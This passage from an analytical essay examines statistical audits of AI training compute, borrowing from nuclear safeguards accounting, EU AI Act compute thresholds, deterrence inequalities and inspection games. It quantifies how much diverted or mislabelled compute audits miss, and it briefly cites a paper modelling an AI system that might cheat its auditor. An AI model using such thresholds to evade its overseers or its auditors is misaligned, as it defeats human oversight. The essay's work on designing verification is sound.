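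### What better measurement can do

For a given diversion, the detection and false-alarm probabilities both depend on the threshold, but how well the test can separate honest from dishonest quarters depends only on M/σ. The table shows detection probabilities at the example facility with the original threshold, with a higher threshold, and with half the original σ.

| Compute diverted in the quarter (FLOP) | σ = 9×10^24, tolerance 1.65σ | σ = 9×10^24, tolerance 3σ | σ = 4.5×10^24, tolerance 1.65σ |
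|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 5% | 0.13% | 5% |
| 5×10^24 | 14% | 0.7% | 30% |
| 1×10^25 | 30% | 3% | 72% |
| 1.5×10^25 | 51% | 9% | 95% |
| 2×10^25 | 72% | 22% | 99.7% |
| 3×10^25 | 95% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Halving σ halves the smallest violation that the audit reliably catches, from 3×10^25 to 1.5×10^25 FLOP, with no increase in false alarms. To get the same result by changing only the tolerance, the auditor would have to lower it to almost zero, and nearly half of all honest quarters would set off the alarm.

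Catching a diversion of 10^25 FLOP this way is even less practical. For 95 percent detection, the tolerance would have to be about −5×10^24 FLOP, so the auditor would raise an alarm even in some quarters when the hardware appeared to have done less work than the developer declared. About 70 percent of honest quarters would set off an alarm. To keep that detection rate with 5 percent false alarms, the auditor would need a σ of about 3×10^24 FLOP, or 1 percent of the facility's compute.

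That would be hard to achieve. Even if the auditor removed all the random error, the systematic error of 1.8 percent would remain, and the smallest detectable violation would be about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. Getting σ down to 1.5 percent therefore requires better calibration of the meters and of the conversion from energy to operations, no matter how many jobs the auditor samples.

Larger facilities also need better measurement to catch the same diversion. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) describes the usual error model in nuclear accounting, in which each reading equals the true value multiplied by (1 + random error + systematic error). The errors are percentages, so σ grows with the quantity measured. A facility ten times the size of the example, with the same 3 percent σ, could divert 3×10^26 FLOP in a quarter, as much as the smaller facility's entire output, before the detection probability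 reached 95 percent.

### The nuclear original

The threshold test comes from accounting for nuclear material. For each part of a plant and each accounting period, the operator calculates material unaccounted for (MUF). The equation in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of material, receives 40 and ships 38. The book inventory is 102 kilograms. If the operator then measures 101.4 kilograms, MUF is 0.6 kilograms.

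Burr and colleagues put the usual alarm level at two to three standard deviations of this balance. If σ for the plant is 0.25 kilograms, MUF is 2.4σ, which sets off an alarm with a multiplier of 2 but not with a multiplier of 3. The false-alarm probability is 2.3 percent with a multiplier of 2 and 0.13 percent with a multiplier of 3. At the example facility, the usual range would give tolerances of 1.8×10^25 to 2.7×10^25 FLOP. The smallest violation that the audit would have a 95 percent chance of detecting would be between 3.3×10^25 and 4.2×10^25 FLOP, or 11 to 14 percent of the quarter's compute.

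Diverted compute makes the measured work larger than the developer declared, which is the opposite of the nuclear case, where diverted plutonium makes the measured stock smaller than the recorded one. A nuclear inspector who doubts a figure can often measure the material again. Computation leaves no stock to remeasure, so an auditor has to rely on what the meters and logs recorded at the time. It therefore makes sense to keep the raw readings.

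The Department of Energy also distinguishes between facilities that handle countable items and those that process material in bulk. MUF should be zero for items, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. For bulk material, some MUF is normal because of measurement error. A data center has both kinds of quantity. Chips are items, so if the developer declares 100,000 and the inspectors find 99,900, the developer should explain the missing hundred. The auditor needs a statistical tolerance only for operations, which are more like bulk material.

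### A 30 percent margin for declared training compute

The best-known official error margin for training compute comes from the European Union. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning it could greatly affect the EU market through its reach or potential for harm. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

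Developers therefore have to estimate their training compute, sometimes before training has finished. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lets them use any method, provided that in their best judgement the true figure is within 30 percent of the one they report. They must also document their assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

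The 30 percent margin is an accuracy requirement for the developer's own estimate. It is not an alarm level, because the annex defines neither a second measurement to compare with the estimate nor the size of discrepancy that would trigger an investigation. The annex also sets no limit on how often an estimate may fall outside the margin, so an auditor cannot calculate σ from the margin without a further assumption.

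For its intended purpose, the margin matters mainly near the threshold. If a developer reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold, and the report would still be accurate enough. The margin is easier to exceed when a developer has to guess its chips' utilization. The European Commission assumes 50 percent utilization in two worked examples. If everything else is exact, the result is within the margin only if the real utilization was between 35 and 65 percent.

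The margin would be far too loose as an alarm level for the example facility. If an auditor accepted any gap of up to 30 percent of declared compute, the tolerance for an honest developer would be 9×10^25 FLOP, or 10σ, and false alarms would almost never occur. But a developer could divert 5.8×10^25 FLOP in a quarter and declare the other 2.4×10^26 with only about a 5 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance. The diverted compute would be enough for five training runs at the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

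A tolerance of 30 percent would make sense only with much less precise measurements. It equals 1.65σ if σ is 18 percent of the facility's compute, and 3σ if σ is 10 percent. The two-chip experiment with power and traffic data implied a σ of about 15 percent for a single job, within this range. With that σ and a 30 percent tolerance, an audit would reliably catch only diversions of about half the facility's compute or more.

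The 30 percent margin is also too loose as an accuracy requirement for declarations in an audit. If "within 30 percent" means that 95 percent of estimates fall inside the range, the declared figure has a σ of about 15 percent. Even with perfect meters, the smallest violation an audit could detect 95 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would then be 49 percent of the facility's compute, or 1.5×10^26 FLOP. This threshold would be lower if the declaration covered many models with independent errors.

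An auditor also could not add up the figures that developers report under the guidelines and use the total as declared compute. The guidelines count the compute that contributes to a particular model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer throws away. Developers can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research, the training of reward models (which score another model's answers during training), and operations that the chips repeat to save memory. All of this work uses the developer's chips and would show up in measured compute, so a developer could follow the guidelines and still leave a large share of its facility's work undeclared.

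### A 6 percent error for audits of compute allocation

The other published figure is an error of about 6 percent. Dean and Larsen, who proposed their audits in November 2026, argue that auditors could limit the error to this level "even under significant adversarial pressure" by adding measures to the basic method. They consider the basic method too easy to cheat. The attacks that worry them most include using compute outside the company and labeling capabilities research as something else.

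This figure covers a different kind of error from σ, because Dean and Larsen are describing how wrong a disclosure could be when a company is trying to mislead the auditor. It also has to allow for wrong labels as well as hidden work. If a company labels a capabilities experiment as safety research, declared and measured compute still match exactly, so a threshold test on the total will not detect the wrong label.

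The figure is based on an argument about how a proposed system would perform, rather than on results from working audits. Dean and Larsen express low confidence in the details of their proposal, and this presumably extends to the figure. Kimpson, by comparison, measured his monitor's performance directly. It detected hidden training after a median of 3 seconds, and he published his code and results so other researchers can check them. However, his experiment involved only one chip, so it is little help in estimating the error in a whole company's accounts.

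How much a 6 percent error would let through depends on what the figure means. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by about a year. Suppose an auditor enforces that cap with a threshold test that would falsely flag a company exactly at the cap 5 percent of the time, and that the error is expressed as a share of the company's total compute. The table compares three readings of the 6 percent figure.

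| Meaning of "6 percent" | σ, as a share of total compute | Estimated capabilities share that sets off the alarm | True share that the audit catches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of honest error | 6% | 25% | 35% |
| The range that contains 95% of honest errors | 3% | 20% | 25% |
| The most a cheating company could hide | 1.8% | 18% | 21% |

If 6 percent is one standard deviation, a company would have to do more than twice its permitted capabilities research before the audit had a 95 percent chance of catching it. If 6 percent is the most a company could hide, it could still exceed the cap by up to 6 percentage points undetected, which is 40 percent more research than the cap allows. The last reading seems closest to what Dean and Larsen intend, since they are describing the error under attack. It is also the most demanding, because a threshold test could achieve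 it only with a σ of 1.8 percent, well below the 3 percent in the error model for the example facility, which is already optimistic.

Auditors could test the estimate by running trial audits at a cooperating company. A separate team would hide or mislabel known amounts of compute, and the auditors would try to find it without being told the amounts. The share of planted violations they found at each size would measure the detection probability for that size, and trials with nothing planted would measure the false-alarm rate.

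## How small a violation the audit must catch

With the tolerance at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, an audit of the example facility catches a diversion of 3×10^25 FLOP 95 percent of the time, but a diversion of 10^25 FLOP only 30 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP. If doing anything dangerous would take ten times as much, the auditor could raise the tolerance and have fewer false alarms. If 10^25 FLOP is enough, the audit will usually miss a dangerous violation. So whoever sets up the audits must choose a *goal quantity*, the smallest violation the audits must be able to catch, before anyone can judge whether a tolerance is too high or too low.

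It makes more sense to base the goal quantity on the harm a secret training run could do than on what the meters can reliably detect, which at the example facility is 3×10^25 FLOP. If the goal were whatever the meters can detect, the audits would meet it by definition, however poor the meters were. A developer would also gain from keeping bad records. If σ doubled to 6 percent, the goal quantity would double to 6×10^25 FLOP, although a secret training run of 3×10^25 FLOP would be just as harmful as before. Once the goal is based on harm, the next steps are to work out the σ it requires and find out whether the auditor can achieve it or, if not, how large the gap is.

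### The nuclear goals of 1977

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not turning the material into weapons. Its standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but defines neither term. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how an advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and gave the agency numbers for four goals in 1977. An account of nuclear safeguards that the IAEA wrote in the early 1980s lists the values:

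| Goal | Value |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium |
| Detection time | Roughly the time a state needs to turn the material into weapon parts: 7 to 10 days for metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, about a year for low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | 90 to 95% |
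| False-alarm probability | Below 5% |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It depends on the weapon, not on the size of the plant or the quality of its scales. The figure is higher for low-enriched uranium because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb.

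Cochran found the detection time for metal reasonable because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. His organization estimates that a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium.

The advisory group offered its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The agency acknowledged that choosing them took policy judgment as well as physics. American officials once proposed a similar list of quantities and probabilities to their European counterparts. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the Americans had done no formal study and regarded the criteria only as desirable goals. A goal quantity for compute would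 probably also begin as a judgment that people can dispute and revise.

### Miller's objection and the replies to it

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that inspectors could not meet these goals at large plutonium plants. Lyman (2005) repeats the arithmetic in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller's example was Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA expected a measurement error of about 1 percent at such plants, and operators normally took a full inventory once a year. Its formula for the smallest loss that accounting can reliably catch has the same factor of 3.29 as the audit of the example facility, because it also assumes 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. With a throughput of about 7,480 kg of plutonium a year,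 the result is:

3.29 × 1% × 7,480 kg = 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. One significant quantity is 8 kg, about 0.1 percent of the yearly throughput and a tenth of σ. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely higher than the 5 percent chance if nothing were taken. To catch the loss 95 percent of the time, the plant would need a σ of about 0.03 percent of throughput.

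The IAEA had answered this kind of objection years before Miller raised it. In its account from the early 1980s, the agency admitted that 1 percent of a large plant's throughput could be considerably more than one significant quantity, but called it unreasonable to set a technically unattainable target. It added that inspectors might still detect a smaller diversion, though with a lower probability. This is true at Rokkasho but matters very little, since the probability would be 6 percent instead of 5.

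The better reply is that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone. They also put seals on stored material, film the ponds that hold spent fuel, and stay on site continuously at some larger plants. These measures make theft harder, but the IAEA conceded that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much surveillance adds to the detection probability. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover. They regard surveillance as a useful addition to accounting but not a substitute for it.

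The IAEA adopted a looser working target for accounting itself, based on what instruments could detect. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, criticized this target in Physics and Society (1990). It was 250 kg for a large plant and still reflected the instruments of the late 1960s. Lovett thought operators could by then achieve an error of about 0.3 percent, which would have lowered the target to 75 kg. But the agency had decided in the mid-1980s not to update it, arguing that this would penalize operators for measuring well. Lovett also complained that when the agency's resources shrank, it lowered its standard for effective inspection to match.

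Lovett was more hopeful than Miller about accounting. He thought that inspectors could detect a loss as small as 8 kg if the operator estimated the material inside the plant every few days instead of once a year. Kuperman and colleagues are doubtful. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent checks have to measure material while it is still in the pipes and tanks, and the accuracy of those measurements limits the accuracy of the result. They also note that the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1 percent in 2001.

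An accident at the British plant Thorp is some evidence for the doubters. Its operator called its near-real-time accounting fully operational in 2001, but a pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Lyman credits the accounting staff with finding the first sign of the leak, when several safety instruments had failed. But the goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, and the leaked solution contained more than 20.

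The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the same significant quantities for plutonium and uranium as in 1977. But the agency now sets performance targets state by state, after considering every route by which that state could get weapons material. If it is satisfied that a state has no hidden nuclear activities, it may check that state's declared plants less intensively. Kuperman and colleagues worry that this weakens accounting at the plants with the most plutonium. The looser working target had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, and Lyman suspects that its removal may have helped to conceal how poorly accounting performed. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), inspectors still have minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but the agency's yearly safeguards report no longer shows whether they meet them.

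Miller's arithmetic seems right for yearly accounting with a 1 percent error, and no one who replied disputed it. Inspections as a whole may catch much smaller violations, but nobody can say how much smaller. A compute regime could avoid part of this argument by publishing the size of violation it wants to catch separately from the size its audits can catch.

### Candidate goal quantities for compute

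Compute auditors have no agreed counterpart to the significant quantity. Baker and colleagues treat deciding which technical rules would achieve a policy aim as a separate and still difficult problem. But trying out a few numbers can show what an auditor would have to do to meet each one.

One candidate is the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. The threshold is not an estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs. Another candidate comes from the scale Baker and colleagues have in mind, thousands of chips for several months. If the example facility's developer diverted 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a whole quarter, those chips would perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

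For 95 percent detection, the tolerance can be no higher than the goal quantity minus 1.645σ. The next table applies this to the example facility, where σ is 9×10^24 FLOP, and gives the σ needed to reduce false alarms to 5 percent.

| Goal quantity (FLOP) | Highest tolerance that gives 95% detection | False alarms at that tolerance | σ needed for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^24 | −1.2×10^25 | 90% | 0.3% |
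| 1×10^25 (European threshold) | −5×10^24 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 1.6×10^25 (5,000 chips for a quarter) | 1×10^24 | 45% | 1.6% |
| 3×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 1×10^26 | 8.5×10^25 | Almost none | 10% |

The European threshold is 1.1σ, so the auditor is in a far better position than the inspectors at Rokkasho, whose goal was a tenth of σ. But the audit still falls short of both candidates. Raising the goal quantity from 10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP would turn an audit that accuses most honest developers into one that works. Fairly crude measurements would be enough for a goal of 10^26, the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule, but a goal of 3×10^24 would require a σ ten times smaller than the example's.

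If the auditor cannot reach the required σ, other evidence might compensate, as cameras and seals are supposed to do in nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues list several kinds that do not depend on adding up compute, including devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programs, and staff interviews. It is hard to put a detection probability on any of them, which is the same difficulty the IAEA faces. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

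A goal quantity also needs a time limit. Nuclear safeguards base detection times on how quickly a state could make a bomb, and the equivalent for compute is how quickly a developer could finish a secret training run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 58 days on 5,000 chips. On all 100,000 chips it would take only three days, so a quarterly audit might not discover it until almost three months after it finished.

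More frequent audits would help catch a run like that. The example facility does less work in two weeks than in a quarter, so the absolute error is smaller. If the random errors are independent from one week to the next, σ is about 2.9×10^24 FLOP over two weeks, and the audit would catch a sudden diversion of 10^25 FLOP about 95 percent of the time. But if a developer spread the same diversion evenly over the quarter, each audit would have only a 13 percent chance of raising the alarm.

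### Fixed amounts and percentages

A regime could state the tolerance as a fixed number of FLOP or as a percentage of each facility's compute. Percentages look fairer, because measurement error grows with the amount of work. But the harm from a secret training run does not depend on the size of the facility that hosts it.

At nuclear reprocessing plants, the same percentage discrepancy can hide more plutonium when the plant is larger. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, this is half to one significant quantity of plutonium. Some commercial plants handle ten times as much, so the same percentage is five to ten significant quantities. Cochran concludes that a state would need a year to divert one significant quantity from a pilot plant without detection, and about a month from a large plant.

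Suppose the example facility grows fourfold, to 1.2×10^27 FLOP per quarter, and σ stays at 3 percent. A tolerance of about 5 percent is now 6×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.5×10^25, and the smallest violation that the audit reliably catches rises from 3×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP. If the regime instead keeps the tolerance at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, an honest developer will set off the alarm in about a third of quarters. To keep both the goal quantity and the false alarm rate unchanged, σ has to fall from 3 percent to 0.75 percent.

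Growth alone lowers σ a little. With four times as many independent jobs, the random error halves to 1.2 percent, but the systematic error stays at 1.8 percent, so the total is still about 2.2 percent. The rest of the improvement has to come from better meters and calibration. It seems reasonable to make these a condition for expanding, since a developer who can buy 300,000 more chips can probably afford them.

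A fixed amount is the more lenient rule for small facilities. A site with a tenth of the example's compute performs 3×10^25 FLOP in a quarter. If the goal quantity is also 3×10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to divert all of the site's compute to reach it, and a σ of 30 percent would be enough. The auditor could use cheap meters at such a site and spend the money on the largest sites.

However, the fixed amount should apply to all of a developer's sites combined. The IAEA considered a strategy it called partitioning, in which a state takes less than a significant quantity from each of many plants, and judged it unattractive because so many operators and staff would have to cooperate. This obstacle is weaker for compute, where one company may run several data centers with the same software and the same small team. If a developer with four sites like the example diverted 7.5×10^24 FLOP from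 each, the total would be 3×10^25. Four separate audits with independent errors would all miss the diversion 39 percent of the time. If the same total came from one site, a single audit would miss it 5 percent of the time.

### When training needs less compute

A fixed goal quantity suits plutonium better than compute, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms continually let developers get more capability from less compute. If the goal quantity represents the compute needed for some dangerous capability, it has to fall over time.

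A legal threshold may move the other way. The European AI Act provides for updating its 10^25 threshold as technology develops. If regulators use the threshold to pick out the most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, they will have to raise it whenever those models start to use more compute. An audit regime that adopted the same figure would then aim to catch only larger violations, even as training a model to a given capability took less compute. Raising the threshold may still be sensible for deciding which companies must test their models.

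Growing facilities and improving methods make the auditor's job harder together, because the σ that the auditor needs, as a percentage, is the goal quantity divided by 3.29 times the facility's compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year while the facility doubles in size:

| Year | Goal quantity (FLOP) | Facility's quarterly compute (FLOP) | σ needed |
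|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.5×10^25 | 6×10^26 | 0.76% |
| 2 | 7.5×10^24 | 1.2×10^27 | 0.19% |
| 3 | 3.8×10^24 | 2.4×10^27 | 0.05% |

After three years the auditor would need almost the same precision as the inspectors at Rokkasho, who needed measurements precise to 0.03 percent but had only 1 percent. Meters are unlikely to improve fourfold every year. Slower trends would delay the problem, but any steady rate eventually leads to it unless the regime limits the size of facilities or relies more on other evidence. The regime also has to allow for future declines in the compute requirement when it sets the goal. If it reviews the figure once a year and expects the requirement to halve in that time, it should start with half of today's estimate, or the goal will be out of date for most of the year.

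How much compute a violation needs also depends on what the developer already has. Erben and colleagues note that most gains in capability used to come from pretraining, but that developers now get more of them in other ways, such as training on data that other models generate. A developer who starts from a powerful model may therefore need much less hidden compute than one who starts from nothing. The nuclear goals handle a similar difference with separate quantities, 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched. An inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is, but an auditor who finds unexplained compute does not know what the developer used it for. The audit's goal quantity would therefore have to be the smaller amount, which is what a developer who already has a powerful model would need.

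## What detection probability to demand

Once a regime has a goal quantity, it has to decide how reliably its audits must catch a violation of that size and how many false alarms it will accept. The 1977 nuclear goals were 90 to 95 percent detection and under 5 percent false alarms. The examples so far have used similar figures, mainly out of convention. A regime could instead derive the two rates from how much harm each kind of mistake does, or from what it takes to deter a developer from cheating.

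### Minimizing the expected cost

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the developer has diverted the goal quantity M. If the tolerance is T, the expected cost of mistakes is:

expected cost = p × (cost of a miss) × Φ((T − M)/σ) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) × [1 − Φ(T/σ)]

Raising the tolerance increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where a small change in T affects both terms equally, which happens when the likelihood ratio at T equals (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) divided by p × (cost of a miss). Solving for T gives:

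T = M/2 + (σ²/M) × ln[(1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) / (p × (cost of a miss))]

So the best tolerance is half the goal quantity if missed violations and false alarms carry equal weight. It is higher if false alarms weigh more and lower if misses do. The table applies the formula to the example facility, with a goal quantity of 3×10^25 FLOP.

| Prior probability of a violation | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best tolerance (FLOP) | False alarms | Detection |
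|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8.5×10^24 | 17% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.5×10^25 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2.1×10^25 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.5×10^24 | 39% | 99.9% |

The conventional rates are ideal if one audit in a hundred covers a violation and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. But nobody can measure either number well. Compute audits have no record of past violations, and any such record would leave out the ones that auditors missed. The chance of a violation also depends on the audit itself, because developers cheat less if they expect to be caught. A missed violation could lead to anything from a slightly better product to a catastrophe. An auditor can estimate what it costs to investigate a false alarm, but not how much accusing an honest party would damage a treaty.

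The logarithm reduces the effect of these uncertainties when measurement is good. In the table's example, a tenfold change in the prior moves the tolerance by about 6×10^24 FLOP. If the goal quantity is 10^25 FLOP, close to σ, the same change moves it by 1.9×10^25 FLOP. With a cost ratio of 100, lowering the prior from 10 percent to 0.1 percent then lowers the best false-alarm probability from 95 percent to 0.4 percent, and the detection probability from almost 100 percent to 6 percent. A guess about how often developers cheat would therefore determine whether the auditor flags nearly everyone or nearly no one, so the formula gives the least guidance when measurement is poor, which is when the auditor most needs it.

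### What an alarm means when violations are rare

Even an auditor who sets the tolerance some other way needs a rough prior to interpret an alarm. Suppose a regime audits 20 facilities every quarter, or 80 audits a year, and one of those audits covers a real violation. At a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the other 79 audits produce about four false alarms. If the detection probability is 90 percent, the expected number of real alarms is 0.9. The chance that any given alarm is real is then:

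0.9 / (0.9 + 79 × 0.05) = 19 percent

Raising the detection probability to 99 percent hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, which would be 20 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With a false-alarm probability of 1 percent and the original 90 percent detection, 53 percent of alarms would be real. But if the auditor reduces false alarms by raising the tolerance instead of improving the meters, detection falls to 73 percent and the share of real alarms is 48 percent. Raising the tolerance further, until the false-alarm probability is 0.1 percent, would make 85 percent of alarms real, but the audit would catch the violation less than half the time.

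Auditors can learn more from the size of the gap than from the alarm alone. Suppose all 20 facilities are like the example, and the one violation is a diversion of 3×10^25 FLOP. An audit that finds 2×10^25 FLOP of unexplained compute sets off the alarm, but the chance of a violation is only about 7 percent. If the audit finds 3×10^25 FLOP, the chance is 77 percent. Auditors should therefore report the size of the gap along with the alarm.

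Base rates also affect how to read test results. Nearly all the alarms in Kimpson's experiment were real, but only because he had planted so many episodes of hidden training. On chips whose operators almost never hide training, most alarms from the same detector would be false. The actual false-alarm rate can also differ from the target. Kimpson's target was 5 percent of permitted windows, but on the test day the detector flagged only 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent of idle ones. An auditor should use rates observed in trials to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real.

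### What it takes to deter a violation

Deterrence has the advantage that it requires no prior. Suppose a developer gains G from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses L if the auditor catches it, and that D is the detection probability. Cheating is worth (1 − D) × G − D × L on average, and honesty is worth zero. Cheating does not pay if:

D > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties. If a company would gain $1 billion from a secret training run but lose $3 billion in fines and contracts if caught, a detection probability above 25 percent is enough to deter it. If the gain is $20 billion and the heaviest available penalty is $1 billion, the detection probability must be above 95 percent, so an audit that meets the usual goal of 90 percent for nuclear inspections will not deter the company.

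At the example facility, the audit's 30 percent chance of catching a diversion of 10^25 FLOP is far below the nuclear goal, but it is enough to deter the diversion if the penalty is at least 2.4 times the gain. Heavier penalties can therefore compensate for poor meters, within limits.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives a similar example from arms control, in which inspectors examine a tenth of a satellite fleet and recognize a nuclear warhead 90 percent of the time. A state that has deployed five warheads faces a 37 percent risk of discovery, which may be enough to deter it. But a clean result gives the inspectors only 43 percent assurance that there are no more than five warheads. So an inspection can deter a violator even if it gives inspectors little evidence about whether a violation has happened.

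*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar argument about a way for customers to check that an AI provider has run or fine-tuned a model correctly. If the provider tampers with a tenth of 1,000 blocks of computation, a customer who checks 1 percent of the blocks has about a 65 percent chance of noticing. The paper calls this chance a powerful deterrent because one detection would permanently destroy trust. By the inequality, 65 percent is enough to deter tampering if losing the customer's trust costs the provider more than about half of what it gains by tampering.

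False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest developer loses F in each false alarm, and the false-alarm probability is α, the condition becomes:

D > (G + α × F) / (G + L)

For the company with a gain of $1 billion and a penalty of $3 billion, the required detection probability is 25 percent without false alarms. If a false alarm costs the company $1 billion in delays and bad publicity, a 5 percent false alarm rate raises the requirement to only 26 percent, and a 50 percent rate raises it to 38 percent. If the regulator instead penalizes false alarms as heavily as real violations, the requirement at the 50 percent rate is 63 percent.

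#### Gains that survive detection

The inequality assumes that a violator loses the gain when the auditor finds out. A secretly trained model may be different, because the developer can copy it, use it to do further research, or exploit it before anyone intervenes. If the violator keeps a share k of the gain after detection, the audit deters only if:

D > G / [(1 − k) × G + L]

If the company in the first example keeps its entire gain even when caught, the required probability rises from 25 to 33 percent, which is still easy to meet. The change matters far more when the penalty is small compared with the gain. If k is 1 and L is less than G, the right-hand side is greater than one, so even certain detection would not deter a violation. A state that expects a decisive military advantage might see its choice this way.

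To solve this problem, the auditor has to find the violation before the gain becomes permanent, or the regime needs a way to take the gain back, such as seizing the chips and deleting the model. No improvement in the detection probability is enough by itself. For a decisive gain, the relevant D is the probability of detection *in time*, which can be much lower than the probability that a quarterly audit eventually raises an alarm.

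#### Alarms that nobody acts on

An alarm also deters only if a penalty follows. If the developer can persuade people half the time that a real alarm was a malfunction, the effective detection probability is half of D. Deterring the company that needed a 25 percent detection probability now takes 50 percent, and even certain detection would not deter a developer that needed 60 percent.

The excuse is more believable when most alarms are false. In the regime with 80 audits a year, a cheat can truthfully point out that four out of five alarms have innocent causes. This share grows as the regime deters more violations, because there are then fewer real alarms. This seems to me the best reason to demand a low false-alarm probability, but the inequality does not capture it unless the effect on penalties is included. Proposals for AI agreements often do not address how to respond to violations.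 For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, covers detection but does not specify what response would deter violations.

### When auditor and developer anticipate each other

So far, the auditor has followed a fixed rule and the developer has reacted to it. But an auditor who expects honesty may audit less, and the developer, expecting this, may start to cheat. The study of these situations grew out of arms control work in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the violator acts strategically. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as an inspection scheme that induces legal behavior.

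A small hypothetical game shows the main results. The auditor can audit thoroughly, which always finds a diversion, or do nothing. The developer can comply or divert. In each cell, the first number is the auditor's payoff and the second is the developer's.

| | Developer complies | Developer diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | −1, 0 | −4, −6 |
| Auditor does nothing | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always audits, the developer complies, and the auditor could save money by stopping. If the auditor stops, the developer diverts, and the auditor wants to start again. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, has both sides choosing at random. The auditor audits with a probability a that makes the developer indifferent:

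−6a + 2(1 − a) = 0, so a = 1/4

This is G/(G + L) again, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 6. The developer diverts with a probability q that makes the auditor indifferent:

−1(1 − q) − 4q = −10q, so q = 1/7

How often each side audits or cheats depends on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty for the developer reduces auditing but not cheating. If the penalty doubles from 6 to 12, the auditor audits only one time in seven, but the developer still cheats one time in seven. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models an AI system and its auditor in a similar way, uses the traditional name for this, the "paradox of penalties". Real people only partly behave this way. In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher penalties did reduce inspections, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

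Avenhaus applied the same reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors should check one passenger in 20, and the fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's figures were close to the recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them. Random checks of a data center would have the same weakness if staff could tell which jobs or weeks the auditor would sample.

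#### Choosing the tolerance in a game

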